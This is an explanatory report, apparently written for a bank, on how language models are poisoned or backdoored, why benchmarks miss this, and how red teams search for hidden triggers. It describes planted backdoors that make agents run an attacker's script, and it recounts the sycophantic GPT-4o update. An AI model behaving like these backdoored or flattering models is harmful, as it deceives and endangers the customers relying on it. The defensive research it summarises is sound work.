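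The poisoned models were more likely to give false information on the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. The team then reduced the amount of misinformation to look for a harmless level, but even when it made up only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Clean models make medical mistakes too, so poisoning did not cause all of these errors. However, NYU Langone, the senior author's hospital, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at this level.

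The researchers estimated that poisoning the same share of the training data for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate.

Yet the poisoned models performed about as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks tested. The falsehoods appeared in answers to ordinary medical questions, so they didn't depend on a secret trigger. The benchmarks were probably a poor match for the harm. Medical benchmarks tend to consist of multiple-choice exam questions. A model may pick the right option and still give dangerous advice when a patient asks for an explanation, and an exam may include few questions on the affected topics. NAAIMES warns of a related problem, in which evaluators who automate their grading drift towards whatever a machine can mark easily.

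Other medical experiments had similar results with different methods. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted falsehoods by editing a model's weights directly, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), models fine-tuned on poisoned data scored close to clean models on three common medical benchmarks.

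Alber and colleagues had more success checking the content of the answers. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationships between them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. If the answer links a drug to a disease and the graph does not, the program flags the answer. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone.

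That is far better than benchmarks that caught nothing, but it still misses about one harmful item in twelve. The 91.9% also doesn't measure how often the program flags sound answers by mistake, which matters to anyone reviewing the alarms. The check depends on the graph being correct and up to date, and TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, includes outdated treatments.

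The experiment is a strong argument against relying on general benchmarks, but quality evaluation can still find constant falsehoods, as the researchers did by examining what the models wrote about medicine. The bank is better placed than a hospital to run such a check, because it has few facts to check and decides them itself. A program that compares every fee and deadline in an answer with the official price list and terms would do for the bank roughly what the knowledge graph does for medicine.

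### Backdoors and ordinary scores

Backdoors are harder to find this way, and very little data may be enough to create one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the 250-document experiment that Anand reports. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models difficult to poison because they train on so much. The researchers tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

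The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

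When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Without the trigger, the model went on refusing, so it would have scored well on a safety evaluation made up of ordinary harmful requests. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Microsoft's finding that fragments of a trigger often work may therefore not hold for every backdoor, and testers could miss one even if they try phrases close to its trigger.

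*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended this work from text to actions. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. This later training used only clean data, in three stages: example conversations, human preferences about safety, and practice on automatically checked command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the finished agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever it met the trigger.

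The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's request without the attacker doing anything. They ran the agent 32 times on each triggered prompt. The table gives averages over three training runs, using the more effective of the two poison designs.

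| Trigger | Model size | Command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts | Command appeared in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts | 50.9% |
| Company name in a file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Company name in a file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
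| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The single-attempt rate better indicates what happens when one employee makes one request. The rate over 32 attempts is more relevant when an attacker can wait for many employees to make many requests and needs only one success. Even testers who knew the trigger could miss the backdoor in the smallest model if they tried each prompt only once.

Repeating one prompt is no substitute for trying different ones. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same 10.9% chance on every attempt, 32 attempts would produce the command at least once on more than 97% of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes must have clustered in particular prompts, particular training runs or both. Results did vary between training runs at this size, from 24.4% to 83.5%.

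None of this affected the ordinary scores, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the clean model. On a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After all the later training, the models took a standard test of 300 command-line tasks. The poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, a difference of about eight prompts. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9% for the clean model.

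After the later training, the planted command never appeared on the standard clean test at any size. On prompts that closely resembled the rare-string prompts but lacked the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. An accuracy score could not reveal a leak this rare, but a program that flagged every attempt to run a script from an unknown server might.

This experiment used far more than 250 poisoned documents. When the researchers tried only 250, the backdoor did not appear at any of the three model sizes, although they ran each configuration only once. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not always enough. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour and measured it straight after pretraining, while the agent had to learn a specific command and retain it through three more stages of training.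 However, the backdoor worked better in larger models, and the largest in this study is small by commercial standards.

OWASP likewise calls regular validation "typically not suitable" for finding backdoors, because the trigger would not normally be in the test set.

A public benchmark is unlikely to include a file path with a particular company's name in it, but that company's own test questions may well do so. In the experiment, the largest model produced the command on about half of all attempts with such a path. The company might therefore discover the backdoor without looking for it, but only if it tested with realistic paths and checked which commands the agent tried to run, as well as whether it completed the task. FINOS suggests sanitised or synthetic data for some security tests, but replacing real company names with placeholders would also remove this trigger.

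### What subject-specific tests add

How well evaluation works depends on which of the four problems the organisation has.

| Problem | Does quality evaluation find it? | What improves the chances |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of quality | Usually, if the fall is larger than the margin of error | More prompts, and the same prompts for both versions |
| Constant falsehood or bias on one subject | Only if the test covers the subject and somebody looks at its score | Questions on every important subject, with answers from an authoritative source |
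| Backdoor | Rarely, because the test must happen to contain the trigger | Realistic names, file paths and documents from the organisation's own work |
| Accidental degradation | Often if it is widespread, seldom if it affects few prompts | The same measures, repeated after launch because faults can begin later |

Subject-specific tests help most with falsehoods that don't depend on a trigger, as they did with the bank's open-weight model. They can also catch a backdoor whose trigger is a topic. If a model gives false answers only when customers ask about disputes, 20 questions about disputes will activate the backdoor 20 times. The tests will miss a backdoor triggered by an invoice code that appears in none of the questions.

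The bank can't test every fact equally, so it should ask most of its questions about subjects where a false answer would benefit an attacker or seriously harm a customer. Payment details, security advice and dispute deadlines need more questions than branch opening hours. On these high-risk subjects, the bank should ask for the same fact in several ways and let the assistant answer in its own words, because the medical models' scores on standard benchmarks were no guide to their written advice.

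Dividing a test into subjects also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test has 25 subjects with 20 questions each, and a clean assistant has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly. If the bank requires 90% on each subject, the assistant fails a subject when it gets three or more questions wrong, which happens by chance about 7.5% of the time. The chance of failing at least one of the 25 subjects is about 86%, so the bank would block most clean assistants.

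Retesting any failed subject with 20 new questions can avoid most of these false alarms. A clean assistant will usually pass the second time, and the chance that any subject fails both tests is about 13%. An assistant that has learned a 7-day dispute deadline will keep giving that deadline.

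## Why have degraded models reached users when nobody attacked them?

Even a well-built test can fail to stop a bad release. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their products worse, and later published accounts of them. Both companies had run evaluations, had staff try the products, and had ways of trying changes on a small group first. No attacker was involved, so nobody had designed these faults to get past the tests, as a poisoner would.

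### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

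The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more likely to agree with users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

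Before the launch, the offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who chat with every new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

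OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the deployment process included none of that work. The good offline scores were therefore weak evidence of whether the model was sycophantic.

The A/B test had a different weakness. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to score well on that kind of feedback. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore tend to do well on the test. The bank would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on customer ratings and then used customer ratings to judge the result.

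OpenAI had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is understandable, since a company that held back every model that felt slightly off would release very little. But OpenAI could have turned the unease into a test. For example, testers could have described the same quarrel from each person's side and checked whether the model agreed with both.

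By the Sunday after the launch, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but customers who don't know about an update have no reason to retest the model.

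### How the goblins got into the next model

A behaviour that nobody measures can persist in later models. When OpenAI first checked how often its models mentioned goblins, in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not seem alarming. OpenAI later found that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

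OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never offered it. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, which makes the next model even more likely to repeat the habit.

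This closely resembles data poisoning, except that nobody intended it. Bad examples entered the fine-tuning data, and removing their original source did not remove the effect. OpenAI's remedy included filtering the training data, as it would after an attack. Filtering was fairly easy here because anyone can search for the word "goblin". A false dispute deadline would be harder to find because a search for "7 days" would also return many true statements.

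### Faults in serving

Three bugs in the systems that serve Claude degraded its responses in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic between servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

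About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought the model. Anthropic says it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

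The second bug, on 25 August, produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third involved the step where the serving software picks the next token from the ones the model considers likely. Since December 2024, a workaround had been hiding a deeper bug there. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and the software then sometimes discarded the most likely token. Whether this happened depended on things like how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

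Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released them first to a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it can write a faulty line of code, see the error message, correct the line and still pass the task. The small share of affected requests would also have made the fault harder to detect. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score could have fallen by only 0.8 points even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. That is less than half the margin of error in the bank's comparison of two versions on 2,000 prompts each.

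Monitoring did not help much at first. The early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the three overlapping bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so there was no clear pattern. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read. Users kept reporting problems, and the volume of reports led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Specific examples from users then helped it isolate the causes.

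Testing the model alone could not have prevented these failures, because none of the three bugs was in the model's weights. The first bug appeared in August, so even an exhaustive evaluation in July could have correctly passed Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and it decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

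OpenAI had similar trouble with Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team investigated complaints for a week and found several smaller problems rather than one large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Accuracy fell when the tool summarised a long conversation several times. A bug in token selection made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used.

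### Changes to the software around the model

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. This time the models and servers were working properly.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The evaluation had detected the loss, but the company misjudged how much its customers would mind.

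On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Few testers leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. The tests did not include this idle hour, which worked much like a backdoor's trigger. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, one by hiding it in most sessions.

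On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to limit the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the exact public version. The bank can easily run broad evaluations for every change to its own assistant's instructions. Its staff will probably edit those instructions far more often than they change the model, and one added sentence can lower the quality of answers on subjects the sentence doesn't mention.

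### When the supplier updates the model

A supplier's update can improve a model on average and still break a customer's application. The main defence is version pinning, in which the bank names the tested version in every request. FINOS's *Model Version Pinning* lists this as a separate control. Under the accompanying guidance, FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, institutions should record why they chose the version, how it performed in testing and when they plan to review or replace it.

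Pinning only postpones the change, because suppliers retire old models and customers must then switch or lose access. Even before then, the service may change. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* warns that many models run with hidden system prompts, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a supplier can alter weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that customers' software uses.

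Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Their program sends the letter "x" and requests a single token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the program averages them over several replies and tests whether the averages have shifted. The team checked 189 model services from 10 suppliers every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six suppliers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one service would cost about $0.14 a year.

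The method works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts whose outputs can change dramatically after even a tiny change to the model, and compares those outputs over time. Neither method shows whether a change was harmful. Either new hardware or a backdoor could trigger an alarm, so the bank would then rerun its own questions.

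A comparison run gives the old and new versions of a model the same questions under the same settings. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports such a comparison of three OpenAI models. Xu and Wu put 900 public test questions to each model 50 times, and counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

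| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
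| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the answers to some questions reliably worse, even when it raised the average score. The bank should expect a smaller share of its questions to be affected, because Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and most questions about fees are easier.

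Instruction following fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the drop shrank to almost nothing (0.04 points) when the scoring program ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the answers might not care about those differences, but the bank's program that checks each answer for unapproved links could miss them if a new version writes links in an unfamiliar format.

Running each question once is not enough. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results had not. Asking the bank's 518 questions 50 times on each of two versions would take 51,800 answers, or about two and a half days of its normal traffic. The bank could save money by asking only the questions about payments and disputes 50 times.

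*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied "negative flips", answers that are right before an update and wrong after it. It found no sign in a model's responses that predicted these flips in every case, so the bank has to ask the questions again after an update to find out which answers have gone wrong.

If the new version fails in service, the bank can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old one, so it should switch weeks before the old version's retirement date. It should also keep the instructions and settings it tested with the old version, because restoring the model alone would create an untested combination.

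### Which of these failures would let poisoning through?

All three kinds of failure would also let poisoned models reach users, though not for the same kinds of poisoning. Sycophancy and goblins reached users because no release test measured them. A planted falsehood or a backdoor can get through in the same way. For data poisoning, this lack of measurement is the most serious of the three gaps, because an attacker can choose a behaviour that the usual tests don't measure.

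Overruling expert testers, as OpenAI did, would be more dangerous with a poisoned model. An attacker wants the scores to stay normal, so the only warning may be one odd transcript among thousands of good ones. Suppose a tester at the bank sees an unfamiliar payment link once and can't reproduce it. The bank's rule blocks deployment only after a *confirmed* severe failure, and a committee looking at a 97.1% score could easily decide that the tester had made a mistake.

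Differences between the tested system and the deployed one matter less when training data is poisoned, because the damage is in the weights and so already in the copy that testers examined. They matter a great deal when someone tampers with the system after the review, for example by editing a document, replacing a model file or changing the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A review completed before those changes could not have revealed them.

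## How do red teams search for a trigger they do not know?

A red team cannot try every possible prompt, so it starts its search for a backdoor by asking who could have planted one, what they would want it to do, and how they would trigger it.

### From suspects to candidate triggers

The team first lists everyone who could have altered the data or the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about attacks on AI companies, lists foreign powers, company employees and misaligned AI systems. The bank's list is more ordinary. For each suspect, the team works out how they could get a trigger into a prompt, because a trigger is useless to an attacker if it never reaches the assistant.

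| Who | What they could alter | How a trigger could reach the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a website | Pretraining data | They type it themselves, or choose words that customers already use, such as the bank's name |
| The contractor who cleans chat transcripts | Fine-tuning data | They print a code on invoices, and customers ask about the invoices |
| The publisher of the open-weight model | The model's weights | Either of these routes |
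| An employee who can edit the document store | Retrieved documents | They need no trigger, because ordinary questions bring up the false document |

Next, the team decides which harmful behaviours to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of roughly 800 backdoored models, assumes that testers know what behaviour they fear. Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why in an online post about the project. Language models have many harmless conditional habits, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would turn up countless habits like this.

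The bank's team picks two behaviours: sending a customer to an unapproved payment page, and asking a customer for a security code. This makes the search manageable, but the team could miss a backdoor that does something else, such as talking customers out of complaining.

The team can now list candidate triggers. The contractor could have used an invoice code, so the team collects the code formats that local businesses use. A stranger might have chosen the name of the bank or one of its products. The list should also include dates, because an attacker may want the backdoor to stay dormant until after the review. The team should also try some candidates together. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack that hides several keys in different parts of a prompt and works only when all are present.

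### Testing a candidate with paired prompts

To test a suspected trigger, the team writes pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains the trigger. A consistent difference in the answers points to the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 such pairs for each backdoor, made by deleting the trigger from each prompt.

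Suppose the bank's team suspects that the invoice code HX-4471 is a trigger. It asks the model each question below 50 times, in a new conversation each time. The results are invented.

| Prompt | Answers with an unapproved payment page |
|---|---|
| How do I pay my plumber's invoice HX-4471? | 18 of 50 |
| How do I pay my plumber's invoice BR-2093? | 0 of 50 |
| How do I pay my plumber's invoice? | 0 of 50 |

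The team includes the code BR-2093 to check whether the assistant handles all invoice codes badly or only HX-4471. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran a similar check on a model they had trained to favour one politician, by replacing that politician's name in the prompts with each of four others. The model showed the planted behaviour in 18% of answers to prompts naming the favoured politician, and in 4–8% of answers to prompts naming one of the others.

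The team should also vary the question. If HX-4471 produces the strange page only when customers ask how to pay, a tester who asks when the invoice is due would miss it.

### What counts as a hit?

For payment pages, a program can compare every link with the bank's approved list, but it would also wrongly flag an answer that warns a customer away from a fraudulent site. Vaguer behaviours, such as harmful advice, are harder to score.

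In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then used eight automated scorers from these papers to judge the same 1,040 answers from two models under attack, and one researcher also labelled every answer by hand. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer, and two scorers differed on which model was weaker.

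| Scorer | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged as harmful 32 answers in which Llama 3 had refused to help, mostly with making bombs or other weapons. The human labels can also be disputed, because they came from one person who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

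Paired prompts cancel out some of these errors, because a scorer that wrongly flags harmless answers will do so with and without the trigger. But missed cases still make the trigger's effect look smaller than it is. If a scorer catches a share *s* of bad answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, a trigger that raises the true rate of bad answers by *d* will raise the measured rate by (*s* − *f*) × *d*. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's tool caught 13 of the 48 answers that the human had labelled harmful and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 992. With those error rates, a true rise of 10 percentage points would be measured as a rise of about 2.3.

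This calculation assumes that the scorer makes the same errors on both halves of a pair. If the suspected trigger is an alarming word and the assistant repeats it, the scorer may flag only the answers that contain it, making a harmless word look like a backdoor. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to write down what counts as harm and consider using more than one scorer. When the bank checks its scorer against human labels, the sample should include answers to prompts with and without the suspected trigger.

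When a red team tests many candidate triggers, some will produce false alarms by chance. Suppose the model is clean, the scorer wrongly flags 2% of its answers, and the team tries 5,000 candidates on 50 prompts each. About 16 candidates will still have at least 10% of their answers flagged. The team therefore retests the highest-scoring candidates on 50 new prompts. A false alarm has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching 10% again, whereas a trigger that works on a third of prompts will almost always do so.

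### How does this differ from jailbreak testing?

Red teams often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A tester looking for jailbreaks can report any prompt that works, but one looking for a backdoor has to find the particular input that somebody planted. Jailbreaks also work on models that nobody has tampered with, so finding one is weak evidence of poisoning.

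Some backdoors don't break any rule that a jailbreak tester would check. For example, a backdoored assistant might give the wrong web address for the payment page it is supposed to recommend when a customer asks how to pay an invoice.

### People and programs

Human red teaming is slow and expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of prompt injection, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking AI models that were carrying out banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attempts, and 386 worked against at least one model. That is about 20 attempts an hour and $52 per success.

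Programs can search faster than people. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from known kinds of failure, uses a language model to write new prompts, scores the answers and produces variations on the most promising prompts. It found 47 confirmed failures in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Three human experts found 12 with the same number of queries, and an earlier automated method found 23.

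Wei and colleagues required the program to cover all six of their categories of failure. Without that rule, the program still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. Their scorer was 89% accurate. One table gives 76% accuracy without the part that compares meanings, but another gives 76% for a version that includes it, so it is unclear how much that part helped.

OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how it drafts an attack, tries it on the target and uses the response to revise it. In a separate experiment with another attacking model, revising attacks this way worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red found more successful prompt injections than human red teamers had in the same scenarios, although Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that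 it does not try.

These advantages may not carry over to hidden triggers. A program can improve a jailbreak step by step because a prompt that nearly works often gets a slightly different response, but a prompt that nearly matches a backdoor's trigger may not. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to their trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so a program could be one word away from such a trigger and still get a normal answer. GPT-Red also receives its reward for any successful attack, so a similar program would probably produce an easy jailbreak instead of finding the trigger.

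Automated searches also depend on someone choosing what to search for. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a program searching a fixed list of harms cannot find what the list leaves out. He gave a Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), which an English-only test would have missed. The exact rate is uncertain because software did the translating and scoring.

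Gaikwad compares this with a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud. Cryptographers had been checking the mathematics, while almost all the fraud came from faulty installations, software errors and human procedures. The bank's fraud investigators have seen real invoice scams, and its support staff know how customers write. They can add candidate triggers that security specialists wouldn't think of, and programs can then test the whole list.

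Hasan and Hossain searched for triggers without a list of candidates. They fed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps, because they expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. They tested this on six backdoored models with 20 everyday starting prompts, such as a request for a joke, and exposed backdoors in five of the models. Repeating the same prompt worked in only one of 120 cases.

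Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) exposed a backdoor, so a tester needs many starting prompts. If every chain had that chance of success, all 20 chains for a given model would fail only about 1.4% of the time, so the method probably suits some models better than others. There were also two false alarms, but stopping after four steps removed both and still caught the same five models. The planted behaviours were easy to recognise because the models produced explicit malicious text, whereas a real payment scam might use an ordinary-looking link.

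### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

Hughes and colleagues tested trigger searches on a much larger scale in July 2026. They fine-tuned six models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to produce roughly 800 backdoored versions. In most of these, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. They also trained clean counterparts on the same kind of data without the poison. The testers had the model's weights and knew which behaviour they feared, but they had no training data, no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger.

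The table gives results for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each of the six models.

| Planted behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Gives strongly negative answers | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Is negative about one named person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

Some triggers were simple, such as the token "pls" or a phrase giving the year as 2027. Others were a group of related names, a slangy writing style, or any discussion of Elon Musk.

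The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. They tested 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17.

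They also tried gradient-based search, which uses the model's calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would make the feared behaviour more likely. The search makes a change, recalculates and repeats, here for up to 300 rounds. None of the three versions ever found the planted trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, because the method does not favour the planted string over any other string with the same effect.

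The simple search also could not reliably separate the trigger from other tokens that acted as jailbreaks. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the ranking did not help identify it. In two other settings the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, and in the second a tester would have had to investigate hundreds of useless tokens before reaching it.

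A model that breaks its rules when someone adds a random token is faulty, and the bank should not deploy it, whatever the cause. But the tester wouldn't know whether anyone had tampered with the model.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured what happened inside the models. They first estimated how strongly the model's internal activity pointed towards refusing a request. They then calculated how sensitive the link between that signal and the model's weights was to changes in the prompt. Writing this sensitivity as σ, they compared its value with and without each candidate:

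ratio = σ(prompt with candidate) / σ(prompt without candidate)

A ratio near 1 means the candidate made little difference. A low ratio suggests the model has bypassed its usual process for refusing. Most jailbreak tokens left the ratio above 0.8, while most planted triggers pushed it below 0.8. A filter kept only candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a ratio of 0.8 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

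This is promising, but the supporting chart averages the triggers into one point for each model size, which hides how individual triggers behaved. The paper also sets the cutoff at 0.7 in its methods and 0.8 in its results, and a real tester would have to choose one without knowing the answer. In an earlier version of the work, Hughes and colleagues found the trigger 42% of the time with a similar measurement, compared with 0% for gradient search. The ICML conference version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that none of the tested techniques reliably revealed backdoors.

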